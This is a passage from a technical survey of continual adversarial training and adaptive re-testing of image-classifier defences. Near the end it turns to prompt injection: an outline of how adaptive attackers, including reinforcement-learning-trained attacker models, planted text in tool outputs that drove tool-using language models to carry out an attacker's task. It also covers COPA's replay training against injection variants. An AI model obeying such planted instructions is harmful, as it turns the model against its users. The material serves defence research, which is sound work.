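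$$L_{AIR}=L_{AT}+\lambda_{SD}\,(L_{IR}+L_{AR})+\lambda_{Reg}\,L_{Reg}$$

where L_AT is ordinary adversarial training on the new attack and the two λ weights set how strongly the network holds on to the past.

When Zhou and Hua tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 in the hard-to-easy order, each kind of replay image improved accuracy under the old attack. The regularizer helped with both attacks.

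### Longer sequences and the price of remembering

A three-stage sequence gave similar results. After training on PGD, then FGSM, then unaltered photographs, AIR had 42.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 21.87% for plain training and 44.36% for joint training. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs, the newest stage, was 76.66%, about eight points lower than plain training but six points higher than joint training. In the two-stage test above, retaining accuracy under PGD also lowered accuracy on the newest stage, FGSM, by eight points.

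In the hard-to-easy order, a simpler method did about as well as AIR. After the first attack, the defender retrains only the network's last layers and freezes the rest. On the same three stages, this gave an accuracy of 44.42% under PGD, 53.63% under FGSM and 73.77% on unaltered photographs, beating AIR on both attacks. Zhou and Hua (2024, supplementary material) infer that features robust to a hard attack remain useful against an easier one. Freezing fails in the easy-to-hard order, because the features of an undefended network are unreliable under attack. A CIFAR-10 network trained on ordinary photographs and then on PGD reached only 30.90% under PGD with freezing, against 45.14% with AIR. AIR's advantage is that the defender doesn't need to know in advance whether the next attack will be harder or easier.

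The supplement extends the sequence to five stages: PGD, FGSM, an adversarial patch (a pattern covering part of the image), AutoAttack and unaltered photographs. After the final stage, AIR had 36.82% accuracy under PGD, compared with 24.62% for plain training and 36.45% for joint training.

Order and attack type matter more than these figures suggest. When the patch came first and FGSM second, AIR kept only 30.46% accuracy on patches, whereas joint training reached 57.76%. This supports an objection in Wang, Wang and Qian's *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025), that AIR may fail when attacks differ greatly. Noisy copies and mixtures of FGSM examples do not resemble patches, so the teacher cannot use them to pass on its response to patches. AIR also fell further behind on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, where it kept 21.07% accuracy under PGD after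 FGSM training, while joint training reached 28.34%.

### AutoAttack and the assumed knowledge

Zhou and Hua left AutoAttack out of their main tests because researchers use it for evaluation and have no established method for training against it. The supplement includes it in two very different ways.

For the attack sequences, Zhou and Hua computed AutoAttack examples on a separate, fixed ResNet-18 and reused them. AIR scored 75.20% on these examples when trained on PGD and then AutoAttack. The test measures resistance to attacks transferred from another model, and Zhou and Hua treat these examples as an easy attack.

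The other test used AutoAttack, which wasn't part of training. After training on PGD and then FGSM, accuracy was 29.33% with AIR and 0.17% with plain training, while a network trained only on PGD reached 34.71%. Zhou and Hua do not state what access the attacker had, but the fall to 0.17% suggests that AutoAttack was run directly on the tested network. If so, this is the most informative result in the two documents. It confirms that AIR prevented most of the loss, though AIR still scored over five points below the network trained only on PGD. AIR changes only the training and produces an ordinary network, so it has no special test-time component that a standard attack could miss.

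Their problem definition also assumes that the identity of the attack is known during both training and testing. This seems to matter little for AIR at test time, because its single network takes only the image as input. It matters more during training, when someone has to notice that a new attack has begun, collect enough examples of it and label them correctly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, relax part of this requirement by giving the defender only a few examples per stage.

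The assumption that old examples are lost is also less realistic for these attacks than for others. PGD is a short program, so a defender who kept the code could make new examples from any labelled photographs. AIR would be most useful against an attack that the defender knows only from intercepted examples, but none of the experiments include one. All the attacks are older than AIR, so the sequences don't test how well it works against attacks designed after its publication. Zhou and Hua report accuracy for each attack separately, without union accuracy, and set no time limit on an update.

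### Keeping a selection of old examples

A defender who may store some data can replay real examples. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (SSEAT; Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) starts with a network trained on unaltered images, adds one attack per stage and keeps a buffer of 1,000 earlier examples.

To choose which examples to keep, the method makes several altered copies of each, for instance by changing its colours or cutting out a piece, and counts how often the network gives the most common answer. If the network labels eight out of ten copies "cat", the uncertainty is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. The method then sorts the examples by uncertainty and picks them at regular intervals, such as every second one when there are 2,000 candidates for 1,000 places. The buffer therefore runs from typical examples to ones near the boundary between classes. During replay, a further penalty keeps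 the new network's output on one altered copy close to the old network's output on another.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against five attacks in turn, all with ε = 8/255. These included SIM, DIM and VNIM, which are gradient-based attacks designed to transfer well between models.

| Method | FGSM | PGD | SIM | DIM | VNIM | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training only | 71.61% | 78.04% | 60.56% | 70.38% | 69.46% | 83.01% |
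| One attack after another, no replay | 68.21% | 72.49% | 73.12% | 71.18% | 73.35% | 60.52% |
| SSEAT | 74.86% | 78.35% | 76.79% | 74.10% | 77.92% | 81.92% |

Replay raised accuracy most on unaltered images, by 21 points, which is unsurprising because the first buffer contains only such images. When Wang and colleagues tested the components separately on a different sequence, accuracy on unaltered images was 81.97% with replay alone, 80.22% with the consistency penalty alone, and 82.92% with both. The buffer is large for this experiment, since it could hold all 1,000 examples from a stage.

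SSEAT's 78% accuracy under PGD can't be compared with AIR's 43%, because Wang and colleagues report all their results under black-box conditions, on attack images generated in advance. Several of their results show that this is a mild test. Quadrupling the perturbation budget to 32/255 lowered accuracy under twenty-step PGD only from 78.4% to 76.7%. In another test with 1,000 training examples per stage, the network classified about 92% of attacked images correctly but only 78.80% of unaltered ones. An attacker who may change an image may also leave it alone, so accuracy under the worst permitted attack can never exceed accuracy on unaltered images. The network had evidently learned to recognise patterns that these attacks leave in images. That has some value against an attacker who reuses old examples, but it is little evidence of robustness to new examples computed on the updated network.

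Two of the same researchers tested SSEAT again in a 2025 paper, using the much larger ImageNet-1K dataset and a different network. After training on FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack and DeepFool, SSEAT scored 56.84% under FGSM and 59.41% under AutoAttack. FGSM, a one-step attack, was more effective than AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks, which again suggests that the attack images were not computed on the network under test.

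They also ran a hard-to-easy sequence in which PGD grew weaker at each stage, starting with fifty steps at 16/255. After the final stage, SSEAT had 21.76% accuracy under the first attack. An ordinary PGD-trained network, updated on the same attacks with the old version as teacher, had 22.71%, so the stored examples brought SSEAT no visible benefit in this test.

Wang, Wang and Qian propose separate parameters instead. Their network has a set of small add-on modules and one routing layer per attack, which decides how to combine the modules. Because the attack type is unknown at test time, another component picks a routing layer for each image. In the five-attack test, this component raised the network's score under PGD from 57.36% to 67.38%. They store only the mean and spread of each attack's features. In the hard-to-easy sequence, however, their method reached 24.12% under the first attack,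 less than two points above ordinary PGD training. They criticize AIR but leave it out of their comparisons, so their experiments don't show whether AIR or stored replay works better.

*COPA* (2026) applies the same approach to language models. It trains a model on nine variants of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, and holds back six more for testing. It replays old attacks of every variant, giving priority to those the model is still vulnerable to. These priorities go out of date as training changes the model, so COPA recalculates them for every stored attack before each new stage.

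### When the classes change and the attack doesn't

Some research with a similar name addresses a different problem. In Mi, Tang and colleagues' *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2025), the network learns new classes over time while the attack stays the same. They split CIFAR-10 into five stages of two classes each and train against PGD throughout. Their network may forget earlier classes, whereas in Zhou and Hua's setting the ten classes stay the same and the network may forget how to recognize them under an earlier attack.

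Adversarial training makes networks forget earlier classes more. With 200 stored examples, a network given ordinary training classified 48.80% of unaltered images correctly after the last stage, compared with 28.18% for one given adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD was 17.86%, while a network trained on all ten classes together reached 50.93%.

Mi and colleagues trace this to the training gradient. Suppose "cat" is an old class, "truck" is a new one, and the network gives an ordinary truck image a 0.05 probability of being a cat. The gradient that lowers the cat score during training equals that probability. An attack on the image raises the probability to, say, 0.40, so the gradient becomes eight times as large. Training on each attacked truck makes the network less likely to answer "cat", and 200 stored images can't compensate for thousands of such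 examples. In Zhou and Hua's setting, every stage contains examples of every class, so this imbalance doesn't arise.

To remedy this, they subtract a larger constant from the scores of old classes than from those of new ones during training, which weakens the push against the old classes. They also choose stored examples differently from Wang and colleagues. They run a ten-step attack on each image, count the steps at which the network is fooled, and allow only images with fewer than five such steps into the buffer. They reason that a small buffer of fragile images would make the network fit an accidental boundary too closely.

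Combined with a variant of adversarial training and 200 stored examples, the two changes raised accuracy from 22.42% to 43.34% on unaltered images and from 15.72% to 19.85% under PGD. According to the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, when the network had to choose among all ten classes, the selection rule improved robustness only if the score correction was also applied. Increasing the memory from 200 to 5,120 examples also helped, raising the accuracy of simple replay with adversarial training to 27.28% under PGD, little more than half of what joint training achieved.

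## Updating within a time limit: regularized continual robust training (2025)

Zhou and Hua measured what a network remembers after an update, but not how long the update takes. An attacker can keep using a new attack until the defender finishes retraining, so a defender may prefer a quick, imperfect update to a better one that takes days. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) includes a time limit in its definition of success and proposes a training method for meeting it.

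The definition comes from *Position Paper: Beyond Robustness Against Single Attack Types* (2024), by Dai and three other researchers. They argue that most defences focus on one type of attack, usually one with an l2 or l∞ limit, and that attackers can get past them by using another. Some researchers already train models against several known attacks at once, and others try to make defences generalize to unforeseen attacks. The position paper calls for more of both and adds a new problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns of attacks one at a time and can update the model after each.

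Each new attack here usually makes a new kind of change to the image. PGD and FGSM, the attacks in Zhou and Hua's main tests, share the l∞ limit and differ only in how they search for a harmful change. Dai and colleagues move from l2 changes to spatial distortion and then to recolouring, so resistance to one attack may help much less with the next.

### Two tolerances and a grace period

Each attack P has a time T(P) at which the defender discovers it. The set of known attacks at time t is K(t) = {P : T(P) ≤ t}. The defender's loss counts the worst known attack on each input:

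$$\mathcal L(h,t)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\ \max_{P\in K(t)}\ \ell\big(h(P(x,y,h)),\,y\big)$$

Here h is the current model, P(x, y, h) is the altered input the attack produces against h, and ℓ is the loss on one input. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the total is the error rate under the worst known attack, which equals one minus union accuracy.

The definition also includes a grace period Δt and two tolerances, with δ_known smaller than δ_unknown. If the defender discovered any attack less than Δt ago, the loss may be as high as δ_unknown; otherwise it must be at most δ_known. A defence achieves continual adaptive robustness if it meets these limits at every moment after deployment.

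A hypothetical company sets δ_known at 0.5, δ_unknown at 0.8 and the grace period at four hours. It therefore needs a union accuracy of at least 50% in normal times and 20% just after a discovery. The last column below uses results from one of Dai and colleagues' networks, and the dates are invented.

| Time | Event | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The company deploys a network trained against l2 attacks | 50% | 69.8% |
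| Day 100, 9:00 | The company learns of the spatial distortion attack | 20% | 31–48% |
| Day 100, 13:00 | The grace period ends, with an updated network in place | 50% | 55.8% |
| Day 200, 9:00 | The company learns of an l∞ attack | 20% | 15.3% |
| Day 200, 13:00 | The grace period ends, with a second update in place | 50% | 35.7% |

The company meets its standard on day 100 and misses it twice on day 200. A third update, after a recolouring attack, would leave its accuracy at 34.9%. To meet the standard throughout, the company would have had to tolerate error rates of about 65% in normal times and 85% during grace periods. Dai and colleagues report accuracies and training times in their experiments but don't set tolerances.

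The grace period starts when the defender discovers an attack, even if someone has already been using it for a year. A defence can therefore satisfy the definition while an attacker secretly exploits the defence. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a defender would need a good monitoring system to find such attacks and reproduce them for training. If discoveries come less than one grace period apart, the defender never has to meet the stricter standard.

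One simple approach is to retrain from scratch on every known attack after each discovery, which takes a long time and so requires a long grace period. Another is to choose a model that generalizes fairly well to unforeseen attacks and never update it, which takes no time but requires a high δ_known. Continual robust training, which Dai and colleagues develop, is a compromise between the two. The defender trains fully against the attacks known at the start, then trains the same network briefly after each discovery.

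### How far an attack moves the logits

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, known as a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Write h(x) for the list of logits on input x, and C₁(x) and C₂(x) for the sets of altered inputs that two attacks can produce from x. The farthest that attack j can move the logits of x is

$$r_j(x)=\max_{z\in C_j(x)}\ \lVert h(z)-h(x)\rVert_2$$

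where the double bars stand for straight-line distance. Write L₁ and L₂ for the average losses under the two attacks, with L₁ the larger. Dai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ρ over a random sample of n inputs,

$$L_1-L_2\ \le\ \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_1(x_i)+r_2(x_i)\big)+M_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

M₁ is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the logits, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. The last term allows for the sample being unrepresentative. With M₂ = 1, a sample of 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, this term is about 0.014.

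A model can't do much worse under one attack than under another if neither attack can move its logits far. For a single image, the losses under the two attacks differ by at most M₁ times the distance between the two resulting sets of logits. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of the distances each attack moves the logits from those of the unaltered image. Averaging over the images and adding the sampling term completes the proof.

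For example, a model might give a photograph of a cat logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". An l2 attack moves the logits a distance of 1.41, to 3 and 2, and the model still answers "cat". Spatial distortion moves them 4.24, to 1 and 4, and the answer changes to "dog". Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the two attacks give losses of 0.31 and 3.05, a gap of 2.74. M₁ is √2 for this loss, so the theorem limits the gap to √2 × (1.41 + 4.24) = 8. If training halves both distances, the limit falls to 4. The distorted image then has logits of 2.5 for both classes, and the actual gap falls to 0.57.

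The same upper limit applies to the difference between the loss under the worse of the two attacks on each image and the loss on unaltered images. Dai and colleagues tracked this difference and the logit movement while training a network further. The two rose together, and both stayed lower in the runs that penalized the movement.

The theorem supports the method less firmly than this might suggest. It requires a loss that changes at a limited rate and has a maximum. Dai and colleagues note that cross-entropy has no fixed maximum and that the error rate does. But the error rate jumps from 0 to 1 when the top class changes, so it fails the first condition. Capped cross-entropy would satisfy both. The theorem also compares two attacks on one model, whereas forgetting is a difference between a model before and after an update. Dai and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. Finally,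 a small gap is not enough by itself, because a network that gives every image the same logits has no gap and can't recognise anything.

### From the theorem to the regularizer

For this reason, Dai and colleagues keep the ordinary adversarial training loss and add the logit movement as a penalty:

$$L_{reg}=L+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r(x_i)$$

Here m is the number of training images, r(xᵢ) is the farthest that the attack in use can move the logits of image i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty is called adversarial l2 regularization (ALR). The "l2" refers to the distance between the logits, so the penalty works with any type of attack. ALR compares the network's outputs on an altered image with its outputs on the original, whereas AIR compares a new network with an old teacher.

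Finding the largest movement exactly would require a second full attack on every image, so the method approximates it with a single step. The paper also tests a version that needs less computation, adding random noise to the image without searching for a harmful change.

When first training the network, the defender can penalize only the movement under the known attack. The theorem also depends on the movement under the unknown attack, and it doesn't guarantee that reducing one reduces the other. On CIFAR-10, the penalty still greatly improved accuracy under spatial distortion, an attack not used in training. A network trained against l2 attacks had 2.08% accuracy without the penalty and 48.23% with it.

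### Which attacks to train on

After a discovery, the defender fine-tunes the network by briefly continuing training from the existing weights. Dai and colleagues used 100 passes through the training images for the initial training and ten for each update. They compared three ways of choosing the attacks for an update.

The simplest way to update the model is to train it on the newest attack alone. A more thorough method, called MAX, runs every known attack on each image and trains on the one that causes the largest loss. With MAX, each update takes longer as the list of attacks grows.

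They adapted the remaining method from a 2022 paper by Croce and Hein. It uses one attack for each batch of images and picks an attack more often if the network performs worse against it. If the running average losses are 0.3 for l2 and 0.6 for spatial distortion, it picks spatial distortion for two batches out of three. An update takes about the same time however many attacks are known. The rest of this section calls this method error-weighted sampling.

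Both MAX and error-weighted sampling are forms of replay, but neither needs stored adversarial examples. Dai and colleagues assume that the defender still has the training images and knows how every earlier attack works, and so can use those attacks to generate new adversarial examples against the current network. Zhou and Hua instead assumed that the old examples were lost.

### Four attacks in a row

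The main experiment uses a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10. The defender knows l2 attacks at the start, then discovers spatial distortion (StAdv), l∞ attacks and recolouring (Recolor), in that order. This was the position after the first update:

| Update method | l2 | StAdv | Union of the two | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 45.45% | 54.50% | 41.05% | 2.78 |
| Error-weighted sampling | 57.88% | 54.27% | 48.13% | 2.40 |
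| MAX | 57.07% | 58.67% | 51.32% | 4.00 |
| Newest attack only, with ALR | 62.22% | 61.50% | 55.04% | 4.24 |
| Error-weighted sampling, with ALR | 59.18% | 65.14% | 55.83% | 3.47 |

Training on StAdv alone cut accuracy under l2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.45%. With the penalty in both stages, accuracy fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%. The regularized network also did better under the new attack, so the penalty preserved the old defence without preventing the network from learning the new one.

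The penalty slows forgetting but does not stop it. Over the next two updates, accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.50% to 11.17% and then 3.93% for the network trained only on the newest attack, and from 61.50% to 47.33% and then 25.77% for the regularized version. By the end, every method that replayed old attacks did much better than either.

### Why average accuracy misleads

After the last update, the networks had the following accuracy under each attack.

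| Update method | l2 | StAdv | l∞ | Recolor | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 42.26% | 2.49% |
| Newest attack only, with ALR | 61.58% | 25.77% | 27.43% | 69.26% | 46.01% | 19.20% |
| Error-weighted sampling | 68.76% | 44.81% | 36.02% | 68.05% | 54.41% | 29.44% |
| MAX | 66.21% | 57.53% | 37.77% | 69.32% | 57.71% | 36.02% |
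| Error-weighted sampling, with ALR | 68.14% | 58.50% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 58.85% | 34.92% |

The network in the top row averages 42.26% accuracy across the four attacks. This is its expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the four at random for each image and never tries another. Out of 10,000 attacked images, the network classifies only 393 correctly under StAdv, and only 249 under all four attacks. An attacker who knows this will use StAdv nearly every time.

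Ranking two defences by average accuracy can also put them in the wrong order. Error-weighted sampling with ALR has a higher average accuracy than MAX but a lower union accuracy.

The last update was unnecessary for the regularized network. Its accuracy under Recolor was already 72.16% before it trained on that attack, and its union accuracy on all four attacks fell from 35.52% to 34.92% after the update. A defender who first tested the existing network against the new attack could have skipped the update and saved more than three hours.

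### What the time saving amounts to

Dai and colleagues compare their method with training a new network on all four attacks from scratch.

| Method | Union | Total hours | Hours for the last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX, from scratch | 37.44% | 61.09 | 61.09 |
| One random attack per batch, from scratch | 30.76% | 13.15 | 13.15 |
| MAX fine-tuning, no penalty | 36.02% | 26.75 | 8.45 |
| Error-weighted fine-tuning with ALR | 34.92% | 26.86 | 3.35 |

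In the paper's main comparison, regularized continual robust training takes 26.86 hours and MAX training takes 61.09, but the regularized method's union accuracy is 2.5 points lower. The hours are approximate, since an appendix lists 55.54 hours for the same MAX run and 11.15 hours, instead of 17.17, for the regularized initial training.

For a defender with a deadline, update time is also a better measure than total hours. Most of the 26.86 hours are spent before deployment, when there is no new attack to respond to. After the last attack is discovered, producing a new network takes 3.35 hours, compared with 61.09 for MAX from scratch, so the update is about 18 times as fast. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues claim only that each step is over three times as fast as training from scratch. That is consistent with a comparison to the fastest from-scratch method, which trains on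 one random attack per batch.

MAX fine-tuning without any penalty takes about the same total time as the regularized method and ends with slightly higher union accuracy. The regularized method's advantage is a shorter update, 3.35 hours instead of 8.45. When Dai and colleagues ran each regularized update for 25 passes instead of ten, the last one took 7.78 hours and union accuracy reached 36.83%, slightly better than MAX in slightly less time. They don't report a version of MAX fine-tuning with the penalty.

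Training can take up only part of the grace period, because the defender also has to reproduce the attack, check the new network and deploy it.

### Attacks on the current model, and a leak

In these tests, the attacks are computed against the network after its latest update, which avoids the mistake of reusing examples made for the previous version. The l2 and l∞ results come from AutoAttack, and the StAdv and Recolor results come from 20-step gradient searches. The tests are therefore far more demanding than those for SSEAT.

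Dai and colleagues measure these accuracies against an attacker who already has the current weights. A leak would therefore not lower the 34.92%, as long as the attacker kept to these four attacks, budgets and search methods. But an attacker with the weights could find a working change for about two thirds of the images without sending the company any queries. The paper includes no tests with a less informed attacker, so its results don't show how much protection the company would lose in a leak.

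The experiments also don't test how much an update helps after the weights have been stolen. Each update only adjusts the previous weights in small steps, so examples made with a stolen old version may well fool its replacement. A defender whose weights have leaked needs a network that makes different mistakes, but the method is designed to add resistance to new attacks.

The StAdv and Recolor figures deserve more caution than the AutoAttack ones. A penalty on logit movement could also cause gradient masking. AutoAttack provides some check on that because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, but the StAdv and Recolor tests rely on gradients alone. There is no direct evidence of masking here, but a rise from 2% to 48% under an attack the network never trained on is large enough to justify testing with other search methods.

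### The first attack matters more than the penalty

Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class selection of larger photographs. They also ran a second sequence that starts with l∞ and ends with l2. Every sequence covers the same four attacks, so the final union accuracies can be compared within each dataset.

| Dataset and first attack | Error-weighted | Error-weighted, with ALR | MAX fine-tuning | MAX from scratch |
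|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 29.44% | 34.92% | 36.02% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 37.23% | 38.24% | 41.48% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette, l2 | 36.31% | 42.62% | 41.40% | 55.31% |
| ImageNette, l∞ | 50.55% | 51.95% | 54.19% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100, l2 | 10.57% | 8.11% | 14.55% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ | 15.83% | 15.96% | 18.61% | 19.15% |

On ImageNette, the penalty helps, but a network that starts from l2 still ends up almost 13 points behind one trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, the penalty makes no real difference in one order and hurts in the other. Dai and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to resist several attacks on that dataset. Another likely reason is that the first stage generalized poorly. The penalty raised accuracy under StAdv only from 4.21% to 6.16% there, so the updates began without the advantage that the CIFAR-10 network had. By the end, the regularized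 CIFAR-100 network was more accurate than the unregularized one under l∞ attacks but less accurate under StAdv, at 10.89% compared with 19.78%.

The order of the attacks had a larger effect than the penalty. Starting with l∞ instead of l2 improved every fine-tuning method on every dataset. For error-weighted sampling on CIFAR-10, changing the order added 7.8 points, while the penalty added 5.5. Defenders can't choose when new attacks appear, but l2 and l∞ attacks are both already known, so defenders can choose which to train on first. Dai and colleagues consider this choice an open question. Changing the order may be the easiest improvement in these results, although two orders are too few to establish a general rule.

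### Attacks nobody has trained on

The higher tolerance, δ_unknown, applies before any update. To study it, Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on one attack and tested them on twelve, including artificial snow, pixelation and a kaleidoscope pattern. With l2 training alone, union accuracy across all twelve was 0.10%, and the penalty raised it to 5.94%. Even with the penalty, an attacker who could choose freely among the twelve would succeed on 94% of images.

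Random noise did about as well as the searched penalty at this stage. One version reached 6.23% after l2 training and 8.36% after l∞ training, but in the l∞ case it reduced accuracy under the attack used in training from 50.98% to 40.59%. When the network was updated by fine-tuning, in tests on ImageNette with 144 pairs of old and new attacks, adding noise lowered union accuracy for many pairs, while ALR raised it for most, by up to 8.66 points. However, ALR tended to reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

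Later work has looked for better ways to choose the training attacks or assumed that the defender has less data. *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also fine-tunes an existing network, aiming to defend it against unforeseen attacks as well as known ones. It guides the fine-tuning with a multi-armed bandit, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are uncertain. Wang and colleagues (2026) study a few-shot setting, which is closer to the situation of a company that has intercepted only a handful of attacked images, whereas Dai and colleagues assume the defender can generate as many attacked images as the training needs.

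## Published defences re-tested by attackers who know the method

AIR, SSEAT and regularized continual robust training were all tested by their own designers. When other researchers attack a published defence, they often measure much lower accuracy than its designers did, mostly because they tailor the attack to it.

In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-tested nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turned each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, which left the attacker no gradient to follow. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The re-test reduced this to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training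 alone. Examples computed on a different model had already reduced accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign because an attacker with less information should not do better than one who has the weights.

Designers then began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that about a third of new defences came with such a test in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences they chose to attack. Designers' common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one.

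One of the thirteen defences was a network that keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps when the image changes slightly. Its reported accuracy with adversarial training was 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by estimating the average slope around each image from 20,000 random shifts, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

Another of the thirteen defences was a detector that, its designers said, caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. It looked for traces that standard attacks leave, such as unusually high confidence after PGD. The new attack gave each altered image roughly the class scores of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught none of the images made by the attack's final version. A network that has learned to recognise the traces of old attacks, as SSEAT's apparently had, may be vulnerable to the same approach.

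### Defences that change with every image

Some adaptive defences change for each image by running a small optimization on it before giving an answer. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine of these in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022).

Seven of the nine defences alter the image, which is called input purification. They search for a small change that might undo the attacker's, for instance by lowering the score of a second network trained to recognise attacked images, and then pass the result to an ordinary classifier. The other two use model adaptation, which leaves the image alone and adjusts the classifier's internal values. All nine are added to a static model that could classify the image by itself, so the fair test is whether the addition makes that model more robust.

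These defences are hard to attack with standard tools because the gradient has to pass through the extra optimization. Suppose a purifier g rounds each brightness value to the nearest tenth, and a classifier f scores the result. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole system is

$$\frac{d}{dx}f(g(x))=f'(g(x))\cdot g'(x)$$

Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so g′(x) is zero and so is the product. PGD then has no direction to follow and stops, even if the attacker could easily change the answer. For example, raising x from 0.43 to 0.46 changes the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5.

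Attackers get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique from the 2018 paper. They run the real purifier when computing the output, but replace it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. The simplest substitute returns its input unchanged, which sets g′(x) to 1. If f has a slope of 2 at 0.4, the attacker now gets a gradient of 2 instead of 0 and knows to raise x.

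Even a smooth purifier can hinder an attacker's search. One of the nine takes 40 steps per image. If each step halved the effect of a small change in the input, the combined slope would be 0.5⁴⁰, or about one trillionth, and if each step doubled it, the slope would be about a trillion. Neither slope would be much help in searching the whole permitted range.

Some of the defences also use randomness, so the gradient from one run may point the wrong way on the next. Attackers address this by averaging gradients over many runs, a method known as expectation over transformation.

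### Nine defences before and after

None of these techniques was new in 2022. Attackers had to find the right combination for each defence, and the best attack differed between defences.

Closed-loop control is a defence that corrects the values in each layer of a classifier. Its designers tested it with attacks computed on the undefended classifier. Croce and colleagues reproduced this test and measured 34.5% accuracy. When they ran the same twenty-step PGD but included the corrections in the gradient calculation as fixed numbers, accuracy fell to 9.5%. A stronger version of PGD lowered it to 5.6%.

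One purifier tries to make the classifier's outputs on two modified copies of an image agree. The attackers averaged the gradients from all the intermediate images, which pushed each of them, not only the last, towards a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%. Another purifier uses a generative model. Its designers had tested it with BPDA, which approximates the gradient, although they could have computed the true gradient. When the attackers used the true gradient and averaged over 200 random draws, accuracy fell to roughly half the reported figure.

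SODEF, which passes an image's features through a differential equation, looked strong because AutoAttack by default returns the original image when its attack fails. SODEF's designers ran AutoAttack on a static model that was already robust, then tested SODEF on the resulting images, more than half of which were unmodified originals. SODEF scored 60.9% on such a set, but 52.2% when the testers replaced those originals with the failed attack attempts.

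The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where ε is 2/255. The last column compares the running time with that of the static model.

| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Static model alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF (differential equation) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| HD (raises the loss summed over all classes) | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
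| Anti-adversary (raises confidence in the first answer) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Agreement between two modified copies | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD (second network judges the image) | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier (second network reads inner layers) | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive reversal (compares views of several images) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
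| Generative denoising | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The 34.5% for closed-loop control is the testers' own reproduction; its designers had claimed 50%.

Five of the static models were already robust, and adding a defence made none of them more robust. Four became less robust, three of them by at most two points, a difference that may depend on details of the test. For contrastive reversal, the testers also had to use batches of 50 images instead of 512, which could have weakened the defence. The 5.5-point loss with AID-purifier is more convincing.

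Generative denoising raised an undefended model's accuracy under this attack from 0% to 33.7%, but it makes each answer take 176 times as long. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network kept 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD with no extra computation at test time. Croce and colleagues still consider the general idea promising, and suggest that such a defence might be worthwhile if it required even more computation from the attacker than from the defender.

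### Language-model defences and attackers who adapt

Researchers often test language-model defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks or prompt injections. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that this is a step back from how image classification defences were tested a decade earlier. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

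The twelve defences work in four ways. Some add instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Others train the model on examples of attacks, put a separate filter in front of it, or run a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about.

The attackers had large budgets. In one attack, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker, gave it the method section of each defence's paper, and ran 32 sessions of five attempts for every test case. In another, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

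The next table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for models that use tools such as email and calendars. An attack succeeds if text planted in a tool's output makes the model carry out the attacker's task. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the system completes when not under attack.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
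|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
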